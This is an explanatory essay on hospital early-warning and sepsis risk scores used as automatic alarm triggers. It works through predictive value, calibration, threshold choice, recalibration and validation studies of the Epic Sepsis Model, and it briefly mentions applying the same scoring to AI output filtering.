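# Automated risk scores as sole triggers: calibration, alarm fatigue and the filtering of AI outputs

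## Scores, thresholds and what an alarm tells you

A risk score is a number computed from data about a case and meant to rise with the chance of a stated bad outcome. Hospitals use such scores to find patients on ordinary wards who are about to get much worse. The outcome is usually death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within a fixed period, such as the next 24 hours. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the system acts when a score reaches or exceeds it. The action may be an alarm, which is an automatic signal for a person to respond (much of the medical literature says "alert"). It may also be a gate, which lets a case through or holds it back without first consulting anyone. Some AI developers apply the same method to model outputs. They score each output and use the score to determine whether it reaches the user, is blocked or waits for a human reviewer.

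The hospital scores have a much longer record. In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) estimate that hospitals use them hundreds of millions of times a year, probably more than any other kind of clinical prediction model.

### How a score is built

The UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is simple enough to work out by hand. A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, checks how alert the patient is, and notes whether they are receiving extra oxygen. Each reading is worth 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) reprints the points table. A patient who takes 22 breaths a minute gets 2 points, and an oxygen saturation of 95%, a pulse of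 105 and a temperature of 38.4°C add 1 each. If everything else is normal, the total is 5.

The response to a score of 5 is a separate decision. Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, describe the Royal College of Physicians' protocol. A total of 1 to 4 calls for a registered nurse, 5 or more (or 3 on any single sign) for an urgent assessment by a clinician, and 7 or more for an emergency team with critical-care skills. They add that these steps are based on expert opinion and that the experts did not consider the workload.

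Most scores get their weights from data. Of the 34 articles on new scores that Gerry and colleagues reviewed, 29 used statistical methods. The developers searched the records of past patients with known outcomes for the combination of measurements that best separated those who deteriorated from those who did not. Some methods yield a probability, but a points total only ranks patients, so a NEWS of 5 does not mean a 5% risk. Only nine of the scores in the review had enough detail reported to calculate an individual patient's risk, and few validation studies had checked calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

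The earliest systems responded to individual measurements without adding them into a score. Cuthbertson and Smith, in *A warning on early-warning scores!*, trace the first to Liverpool, Australia, where a single abnormal measurement was enough to call the hospital's Medical Emergency Team. In 1997 Morgan, Williams and Wright published the first score that summed several signs, five of them according to *Monitoring Vital Signs*, with up to 3 points each. Many local variants followed, and in 2012 the Royal College of Physicians issued NEWS as a common standard, adapting a score that researchers had derived from 198,755 sets of observations. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, note that NHS England now mandates a 2017 revision, NEWS2, for ambulances and acute hospitals. Electronic records then made it possible to stop calculating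 scores by hand. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe a score built by gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary score inside a widely used US records system, recomputes every 15 minutes, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. The same company makes the Epic Sepsis Model, the best-documented case of a score used as a hospital alarm.

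### Ten thousand patients

In a hypothetical example, a hospital scores 10,000 patients, 300 of whom will have the bad outcome, so the base rate is 3%. At the chosen threshold, the score flags 60% of the patients who will have the outcome (its sensitivity) and leaves 88% of those who will not have it unflagged (its specificity).

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
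| Alarm | 180 | 1,164 | 1,344 |
| No alarm | 120 | 8,536 | 8,656 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The alarm sounds 1,344 times, and 180 of those alarms are true. The share of alarms that are true, here 13.4%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). Its reciprocal is the number needed to evaluate (NNE), which means staff must check about seven and a half alarms to find one patient in trouble. The score also misses 120 patients in trouble. Patients with no alarm have a 1.4% risk, roughly half the risk across all patients.

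Most of the alarms from a score with 88% specificity can still be false. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) uses the layout of the table to explain why. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column, either the patients who have the outcome or those who do not, so they do not change when the columns change size. The PPV is calculated along a row, which mixes the two columns, so it depends on their relative sizes. Here the right-hand column holds 32 times as many people as the left, so the 12% of patients without the outcome who trigger an alarm outnumber the 60% of patients with the outcome who do.

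### Bayes' rule for alarms

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For an alarm the rule is:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the alarm sounds for patients who will have the outcome with how often it sounds for those who will not. In the example it is 0.60 / 0.12, or 5. The odds before the alarm are 300 to 9,700, or about 0.031, and multiplying them by 5 gives 0.155. Dividing the new odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.155 / 1.155, or 13.4%, which is the PPV from the table.

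The alarm is informative, since it multiplies the odds by five, but 87% of alarms are still false. At this base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to reach about 32 for an alarm to be as likely true as false. With sensitivity still at 60%, that requires a specificity above 98%.

Even very good tests can produce mostly false positives when a condition is rare. Parikh and colleagues describe an eye scan for glaucoma with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity, in a population where 2.5% have the disease. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan is 20, but a patient with that result has only about a 34% chance of having glaucoma (the paper gives 37.5% because of intermediate rounding). *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) gives the more extreme example of an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV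 on an assay with 99.5% specificity. Only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus at the time, so her chance of infection after the positive result was about 4%.

Two studies of NEWS at a threshold of 5 show how the base rate affects PPV on real wards. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) used records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. NEWS had a sensitivity of 51.5% and a specificity of 94.5% for death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Baeyens and colleagues followed 511 frail patients on Belgian geriatric wards over a 12-hour window, with a much broader outcome that included urgent medical treatment. In that study, the sensitivity was 30.3% and the specificity 96.7%. The likelihood ratio works out at a little over 9 in both studies, but the PPV was 9.5% at Yale and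 36.5% in Belgium. The PPVs differ because the outcome followed roughly 1% of observations at Yale and 6% in Belgium, judging by the published figures. Readers can therefore learn little about a score from its PPV unless they also know which patients and outcome were studied.

Machine learning can raise the likelihood ratio, which helps, but the base rate stays where it was. In the Yale comparison eCARTv5 reached a ratio of about 19, twice that of NEWS at similar sensitivity, and its PPV was 17.3%. (Edelson and Churpek are among the developers of eCARTv5, so the ranking deserves some caution. The arithmetic does not depend on it.)

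### Moving the threshold

Everything so far assumes a single threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate, but it also triggers more alarms for patients who will not. Holland and Kellett pooled the published results for NEWS and deaths within 24 hours. A threshold of 3 would trigger on 27% of observations and catch 88% of the deaths, compared with 9% and 73% at a threshold of 5, and 4% and 56% at 7. The NNE falls from about 56 at a threshold of 3 to about 17 at 7. These figures can't determine the right threshold, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a death compared with making an unnecessary visit, and on how many visits the staff can make.

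Researchers often summarise a score's performance across all possible thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will have the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who will not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. This ability to rank patients by risk is called discrimination.

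Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out two defects in the AUROC as a guide to alarms. It does not account for the base rate, and it averages over thresholds that no hospital would use. They illustrate this with two sample scores on a ward where about 2 patients in 100 deteriorate each day. The first has the higher AUROC, 0.93 against 0.88. At a workable threshold, it detects 85% of deteriorations at a PPV of about 11%, or 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second detects 70% at a PPV of 30%, with 6 calls a day. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second, but the AUROCs would not show why. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend reporting the sensitivity at each plausible threshold, together with the PPV, the NNE or the expected number of alarms.

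Hospitals score the same patient many times, so these figures depend on whether they count observations or hospital stays. Both counts are valid, but they give quite different results. In the Yale data, NEWS was 5 or more in 6% of observations, but 32% of stays included at least one such reading. Sensitivity also rises, from 51.5% of the observations that preceded a deterioration to 84% of the stays that contained one, because an alarm at any earlier point in the stay counts as a success. The invented example leaves out this complication by giving each patient one score, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

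Studies can also count a successful alarm as false. If a nurse answers an alarm, treats the patient and prevents the collapse, the records show an alarm with no bad outcome after it. Holland and Kellett compare NEWS to a fire alarm, which should be judged by the fires it helps to put out, not by the number of buildings it correctly predicts will burn down. Morgan and his colleagues made the same case for the original score, which they meant as a way to bring skilled help to the bedside, not as a predictor. The objection is sound, but it can hardly account for a PPV of 13%. To explain most of the 1,164 false alarms in the example, staff would have to be preventing several times as many bad outcomes as they fail to prevent.

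### Four arrangements

The consequences of a PPV of 13.4% depend on what the hospital has set the threshold to trigger. Scott and colleagues review studies that used the same score in several ways.

In the mildest arrangement, staff just see the score. One American hospital system continuously displayed NEWS to the whole care team, next to vital signs and laboratory results. Clinicians combine the score with everything else they know about the patient, and in the pure form of this arrangement no threshold triggers an alert or action.

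A system can go further and alert staff directly, as in one US emergency department, where a NEWS of 5 sent a text message to the pagers of the charge nurse and the physician. In the example, this arrangement produces all 1,344 calls, and staff have to sort the 180 true alarms from the 1,164 false ones. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think a PPV well below 50% can be acceptable here, because the outcome is grave and a brief look at the patient is enough to confirm or dismiss the warning. The argument holds only if someone looks at the patient after every alarm.

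A hospital can also put a second test between the score and the alarm. Baeyens and colleagues found that of 297 observations with an extreme value on a single vital sign, only 5 preceded a clinical event, and they advise nurses to recheck all the vital signs at once when such a value appears. Suppose the invented hospital retests its 1,344 flagged patients with another test of 60% sensitivity and 88% specificity. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios multiply (5 × 5) and the PPV rises to 44%, with 108 of 248 alarms true. But the second test misses 72 more patients, and because it is given only to flagged patients, it cannot find those the score missed, so the total missed rises to 192. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the second test uses the same vital signs as the first, it will tend to repeat the same errors, and the gain in PPV will be smaller.

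The last arrangement is a gate, where the score triggers an action without human review. Ward scores are seldom used this way. One emergency department went part of the way. A NEWS of 7 at triage set off a "code sepsis", modelled on the call for a trauma team, while a score of 5 or 6 led only to a spoken warning and a sticker on the chart. The code mobilised staff, who could still decide against treatment. With a true gate, all 1,164 false positives in the example would lead to action on the wrong patients, and nobody could stop it beforehand.

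A score is a sole trigger when crossing the threshold is enough to set off the alarm or the action, with no second test or human check in between. The displayed score and the screened alarm don't meet this definition, but the gate does. The direct alarm to a person also does, even though that person then decides about the treatment, because the score alone determines whether the alarm interrupts them.

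## What calibration is and when a threshold needs it

When a score alone sets off an alarm, nobody checks the number before it takes effect. A hospital that sets the alarm to sound at a 10% risk is relying on patients with that score having a risk of about 10%. If they do, and the same holds for every other score, the score is calibrated. In symbols,

P(outcome | score = s) = s

for every value s that the score takes. Of all the patients scored 2%, 2% have the outcome, and of those scored 60%, 60% do. The definition needs a score that is a probability, so it doesn't apply to NEWS until someone works out the risk that goes with each points total.

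The equation applies to groups of patients, so a score can be calibrated even if half of the patients scored 10% have a true risk of 2% and the other half 18%.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels, each stricter than the one before.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall rate of the outcome. A common check is the observed/expected ratio, which divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio below 1 means the score overestimates risk. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues describe in *Perioperative risk scores* (2024) how EuroSCORE, a score for patients having heart surgery, came to predict more than twice the mortality that hospitals observed, a ratio below 0.5.

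Weak calibration also concerns the spread of the predictions. The test is to fit the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

to patients whose outcomes are known. Ideally the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. In an example from Bedford and colleagues, a model might predict a risk near 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome, and near 0% for patients of whom 25% do. The usual cause is overfitting, where a model has learned the noise in its development data. A slope above 1 means that the predictions stay too close to the average. Researchers often estimate the intercept separately with the slope held at 1, and a negative value then means that risks are too high overall.

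Moderate calibration, defined by the equation at the start of this section, is what most people mean by calibration. Strong calibration requires the same agreement between predicted and actual risk for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian. In one of their simulations, they gave a model four predictors, two weighted too high and two too low. The errors cancelled out among patients with the same predicted risk, so the model was moderately calibrated even though it was wrong about most individual combinations. Even a model with the correct formula missed strong calibration when fitted to 10,000 simulated patients, and it took ten million to get nearly perfect results.

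A calibration plot shows moderate calibration. Predicted risk is on the horizontal axis and the observed rate is on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated score follows the diagonal. Where the curve lies below the diagonal, the score overestimates risk. If the predictions are too extreme, the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed at 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high and too extreme.

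No single patient has an observed rate, so the analyst must either group patients with similar predictions or draw a smooth curve through the outcomes. Both methods need a lot of data. The 2016 hierarchy paper recommends at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. On a ward with a base rate of 3%, finding 200 patients with the outcome requires data on nearly 7,000 patients, and most of their scores will be far below any threshold the hospital would consider.

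### Good ranking with bad numbers

The AUROC cannot reveal these problems because it depends only on the order of the scores. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves that order, so the AUROC stays the same. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a heart-attack model whose predicted risks are 20 times too low. Its AUROC is unaffected, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment.

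QRISK2 and the NICE version of the Framingham model both estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers tested them on two million patients in the UK. According to Van Calster and colleagues, their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore mean selecting nearly twice as many men for treatment.

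Calibration alone isn't enough either. The hypothetical hospital from the previous section had a base rate of 3%. If it gave every patient a score of 3%, the score would be moderately calibrated, because 3% of the patients with that score would have the outcome. But the score would be useless, because its AUROC would be 0.5 and any threshold would set off an alarm for everyone or for no one.

### Splitting the Brier score

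The Brier score measures both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are calculated by grouping patients who have the same predicted risk. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's predicted risk and its observed rate. Despite its name, it measures error, and it is zero when the score is moderately calibrated. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and the base rate, so it grows as the score separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it doesn't depend on the score. *Weighted Brier score decompositions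 for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that uncertainty equals the Brier score of someone who always predicts the base rate.

In the hypothetical hospital, suppose the score gives only two values, 13.4% to the 1,344 patients with an alarm and 1.4% to the rest. Those are the true rates, so reliability is zero. Uncertainty is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291, and resolution is 0.0017, which makes the Brier score 0.0274. If the score instead gives the first group 40%, the ranking and resolution stay the same, but reliability rises to 0.0095 and the Brier score to 0.0369. That is worse than the 0.0291 from predicting 3% for everyone, even though the score still identifies the patients at higher risk.

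*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives reliability as the difference in Brier score between the original forecast and a recalibrated one, and resolution as the difference between the recalibrated forecast and the base rate. Replacing 40% with 13.4% therefore removes the whole reliability error but cannot increase the resolution, which takes better information about the patients. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves a general version of this for every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the gain from recalibration tends to be smaller in practice than the terms calculated from a sample suggest.

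### Where to put the threshold

A hospital can derive its threshold from the consequences of responding. Let H be the harm of responding to a patient who didn't need it, and B the benefit of responding to one who did. If the patient's risk is p, a response has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. These are equal when

p* = H / (H + B)

and it makes sense to respond to anyone whose risk is higher.

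Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, use the example of surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if they treat it, and 5% if they operate on a benign tumour. Treating a cancer therefore has a benefit of 80 percentage points and an unnecessary operation a harm of 5, so p* is 5/85, or about 6%. Minimising the number of misclassified patients gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary operation. In their data, this produced a threshold of 31%, which would have cut sensitivity from 98% to 88%.

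The threshold also depends on the response. A quick look from a nurse does little harm when the patient is fine, so H and p* are both low. A gate that acts on the patient without a human check does more harm when it is wrong, so it needs a higher threshold on the same score.

Suppose a hospital decides that one needed visit is worth nine needless ones. The harm-to-benefit ratio (H:B) is then 1:9, and the threshold (p*) is 10%. If the score is calibrated, patients scored at 10% will produce nine false alarms for each true one, which is the ratio the hospital accepted. But if their real risk is 4%, they will produce 24 false alarms for each true one. Wynants and colleagues therefore state that harms and benefits alone determine the threshold only if the score is calibrated.

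The exchange rate at the threshold is different from the PPV, which averages over everyone above it, including patients at much higher risk. Net benefit, introduced by Vickers and Elkin in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), adds up the consequences for the whole flagged group:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p* / (1 − p*)

The last fraction equals H/B, so the formula counts the true alarms and subtracts the false ones, weighted by the agreed ratio of harm to benefit. With p* at 10%, the hypothetical hospital's 180 true alarms and 1,164 false ones give 180 − 1,164/9, or about 51 per 10,000 patients. The alarm is worth as much as one that found 51 patients in trouble and raised no false alarms. Having no alarms would score zero, and an alarm for every patient would score about −778. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, for hospitals that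 don't agree on the harms and benefits.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, turns these comparisons into two tests. An alarm beats no alarms exactly when its PPV is above p*, and it beats an alarm for everyone exactly when the event rate among unflagged patients is below p*. The hypothetical hospital passes both, since its PPV is 13.4%, the event rate among its unflagged patients is 1.4%, and p* is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues prove that a moderately calibrated score will, on average, do at least as well as both alternatives at any threshold, which weak calibration does not guarantee. Hoessly adds that even moderate calibration guarantees this only for patients as a whole, so a score can still do harm within a subgroup.

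A score can pass both tests and still lose much of its possible benefit. Suppose that 400 of the 1,344 flagged patients were scored just above 10% but had a true risk of 4%. They would account for 16 true alarms and 384 false ones, and flagging them would lower the net benefit from 77 to 51. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, count such a loss as clinical harm, even if the score still beats both alternatives. Most of the damage comes from errors near the threshold, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* also finds, because those errors change who gets a response. With a threshold of 10%, a patient whose 60% risk is overestimated as 80% is flagged either way.

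When a hospital uses net benefit to judge alarms, the formula gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first. If staff respond more slowly after many false alarms, net benefit understates the harm those alarms do.

### Can local tuning replace calibration?

The case against putting a threshold on an uncalibrated score goes like this:

1. Responding to a patient does more good than harm only if the patient's risk is above p*.
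2. A threshold commits the hospital to respond to every patient who reaches it and to no one below it.
3. The threshold is therefore justified only if there is good reason to think that risk passes p* at that score.
4. An uncalibrated score provides no such reason, because patients scored 10% could have almost any risk.
5. So a threshold on an uncalibrated score is unjustified.

The first three steps follow from the derivation of p*, provided that risk rises with the score. The problem is the move from step 4 to step 5, because the hospital may have evidence other than the number itself. It can search its own records for the score at which one patient in ten went on to deteriorate, and put the threshold there. This works whether that score is 10%, 35% or 5 points, as long as the score ranks patients well. Hoessly supports the objection, showing that moderate calibration is sufficient but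 not necessary for a score to beat both alternatives.

The objection is correct that a single alarm does not need calibration across the whole range. But the hospital did check calibration at one point on the curve when it found the score at which the risk is 10%. The conclusion should therefore be only that a threshold is unjustified unless someone has checked the risk of patients at or near it. A hospital that takes a threshold from the manufacturer, or from a paper about other patients, has not made this check.

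A local check is valid only while the patients, their care and the data stay the same. It is also less precise than it looks, because few patients score close to the threshold. Wynants and colleagues point out that a different sample from the same population could give a different optimal threshold. And the check covers only one exchange rate. If the hospital loses half its night staff and needless visits do more harm as a result, it has to go back to the records. With a calibrated score, it could recalculate p* instead.

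Many hospitals and researchers also set the threshold somewhere other than p*, often by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Flagging one more patient with risk p raises the expected sensitivity by p divided by the number of patients with the outcome, and lowers the expected specificity by (1 − p) divided by the number without it. These changes cancel out when p equals the base rate, so the method puts the threshold there. On a ward with a base rate of 3%, this means about 32 false alarms for each true alarm among patients at the threshold, however burdensome the response is.

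### The malnutrition score at Mount Sinai

Since 2020, five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai health system have used MUST-Plus, a machine-learning score that estimates each inpatient's probability of malnutrition every day. Dietitians use it to decide whom to see first. Each hospital chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity on its own patients, and the thresholds ranged from 44% to 58%.

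*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's predictions with dietitians' diagnoses. It used data from 49,652 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022 to fit corrections to the predictions, and from 17,278 admitted in the first nine months of 2023 to test the corrections. Dietitians diagnosed malnutrition in about 24% of the first group and 23% of the second.

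The score ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its probabilities were much too high. The calibration intercept was −1.17 and the slope 1.37. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the intercept alone gives the true risk for those patients, about 24%. Predicted and observed risks differed by 19 percentage points on average.

The score overestimated risk more for women than for men. The intercept was −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men, so a prediction of 50% corresponded to a risk of about 18% in women and 29% in men. A hospital using one cut-off for both was therefore sending dietitians to women at lower risk than the men they saw. The difference between Black and White patients was smaller, with intercepts of −1.07 and −1.17, and existed even though the score ranked patients within each group equally well.

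The score overstated risk by a factor of about two, but local tuning of the thresholds had compensated for much of this error. By the fitted equation, the hospitals' cut-offs of 44% and 58% correspond to true risks of roughly 18% and 33%. These are reasonable thresholds because they fall on either side of the base rate, about where balancing sensitivity and specificity should put them.

Two features of the study make the size of the error uncertain. It included only patients whom a dietitian had assessed, and the score influenced who was assessed. Liou and colleagues also used each patient's highest prediction during the stay, which would raise the predicted risks even if the daily predictions were calibrated. Neither feature obviously explains the gap between women and men.

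### Correcting the numbers

The usual remedies leave the model unchanged and adjust its output with a function. The simplest is intercept correction, which adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds and so multiplies their odds by the same factor. This corrects mean calibration. At Mount Sinai it cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 19 points to 4, but the largest gap was still 22 points because the slope had not changed.

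Platt scaling estimates a slope as well as an intercept. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's output into a probability. When the output is already a probability in log-odds form, the equation is the same one used to test for weak calibration. Liou and colleagues used this version, which they called logistic recalibration, and it reduced the average gap to 1 point and the largest to 3. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* also fits an S-shaped curve to the model's output before calculating net benefit at thresholds of 5% to 20%.

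Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it cannot correct every calibration curve. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts patients by score and merges neighboring groups wherever the observed rate drops from one to the next, until no drops remain. This can correct a kink in the curve that Platt scaling would miss, but it needs more data and fits noise when data are scarce. It also gives all patients in a merged group the same risk, so a threshold can no longer separate them.

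A hospital that recalibrates a risk score also needs to reset its threshold. After logistic recalibration at Mount Sinai, specificity rose from 74% to 93% and PPV from 47% to 60%, but sensitivity fell from 75% to 35%. The score still ranked patients in the same order. The cut-offs apparently stayed the same, even though 50% on the new scale corresponds to about 70% on the old one. Liou and colleagues expect that lower thresholds would restore the sensitivity. By the formula for p*, a cut-off of 50% is right only if an unnecessary visit from a dietitian does as much harm as a needed visit does good, which is hard to believe.

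None of the three methods can make a score rank patients better. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, use Murphy's terms to say that statistical correction can always improve reliability but never resolution. If two patients have the same score but very different risks, a curve applied to the score will give both the same corrected score. For the same reason, one curve for all patients cannot close a gap between groups. At Mount Sinai, the intercepts for women and men ended up only 0.11 apart, which suggests that the researchers fitted a separate curve for each sex. That amounts to adding sex to the model. Swaminathan and colleagues make the equivalent point about race and note that researchers generally disapprove of such an adjustment without a strong causal reason.

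Recalibrated predictions can also be right on average but still too extreme. *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability of a multitask perioperative prediction model'* reports calibration in outside hospitals after the predictions were recalibrated with a flexible curve. The intercepts were all close to zero, but the slope was as low as 0.477 for some complications, so those predictions were still far too extreme.

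Researchers disagree about how quickly to recalibrate. Van Calster and colleagues advise considering an update whenever a score is poorly calibrated in a new setting. Swaminathan and colleagues cite that advice as an example of adjusting the numbers without asking why they are wrong, which they oppose. They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It was developed at one hospital and is miscalibrated at a second because the two grade tumour samples differently. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's grading, the original model will soon be well calibrated there, and a recalibrated one will not. They accept that a full investigation takes expertise and data that hospitals may not have. A hospital whose alarm is already running can't wait for a full investigation, but it can move the threshold to the score that corresponds to p* in its own records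 and leave the model unchanged until it knows the cause.

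## How deployed scores have performed as hospital alarms

The Epic Sepsis Model may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026). Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and about one in three people who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors sometimes miss the vague first signs, so an alarm could help.

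Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and uses a penalty to keep the weights small. The model was built on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the records system recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommended setting the alarm at a score between 5 and 8.

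### Version 1 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 at a threshold of 6 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Their published counts can be set out in the same kind of table as the hypothetical hospital's.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
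| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm would have sounded in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Much of that 12% reflects the 6.6% base rate. The likelihood ratio works out to only 1.9, compared with 5 for the invented score. Patients who never reached the threshold still had a 5.4% risk of sepsis.

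The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Calibration was also poor, and correcting the probabilities would not have improved the ranking of patients.

Wong and colleagues also compared the alarm with what doctors were already doing. By three hours after sepsis began, doctors had given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the alarm caught and to 60% of the 1,709 it missed. These figures imply that doctors treated about two-thirds of the sepsis cases promptly, twice the share that the score flagged.

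Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, but that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

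The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a hospital committee had chosen it for the hospital's own alarms. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than the 67% of cases already missed. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC either. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, since finding them might well have been worth the effort. But staff would have had to check 6,971 patients to find them, or 38 for each one.

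### What counts as sepsis

The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, together with a second rule that combined diagnosis codes with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, says Epic predicted the wrong thing, not that it made an error in its analysis. He explains that hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways, and that a model trained on Epic's definition learns to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them.

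Some evidence suggests that the definition of sepsis accounts for part of the gap. Dutta and colleagues cite another validation of version 1, by Cull and colleagues, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

Dutta and colleagues directly measured how the definition of sepsis affects the results, though for version 2 of the model. They scored 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024 and applied three definitions to the same patients. They calculated PPVs at thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity against false alarms. Under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, which combines a suspected infection with a marked worsening of organ function, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, the AUROC was 0.89 and the PPV was 11.4%. Under SEP-1, the basis of the federal quality measure, the corresponding figures were 1.2%,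 0.94 and 6.8%. Under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, they were 2.0%, 0.85 and 5.9%.

The SEP-1 definition of sepsis gave the highest AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, largely because it counted fewer than half as many cases. If a hospital compares two sepsis scores using results from different papers, the difference could easily come from how the papers defined sepsis rather than from the scores.

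### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

Version 1 used antibiotics among its predictors. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test (a blood test for signs that organs are short of oxygen) and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and the score rises and triggers an alarm. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher reviewing the record would count the alarm as a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before it sounded. This problem is called label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it.

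In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020 for signs that staff suspected sepsis before the patient met the criteria for it. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, they found at least one earlier order or treatment suggesting such suspicion. They calculated the performance of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model three times, each time with an earlier cutoff for the scores they included.

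| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
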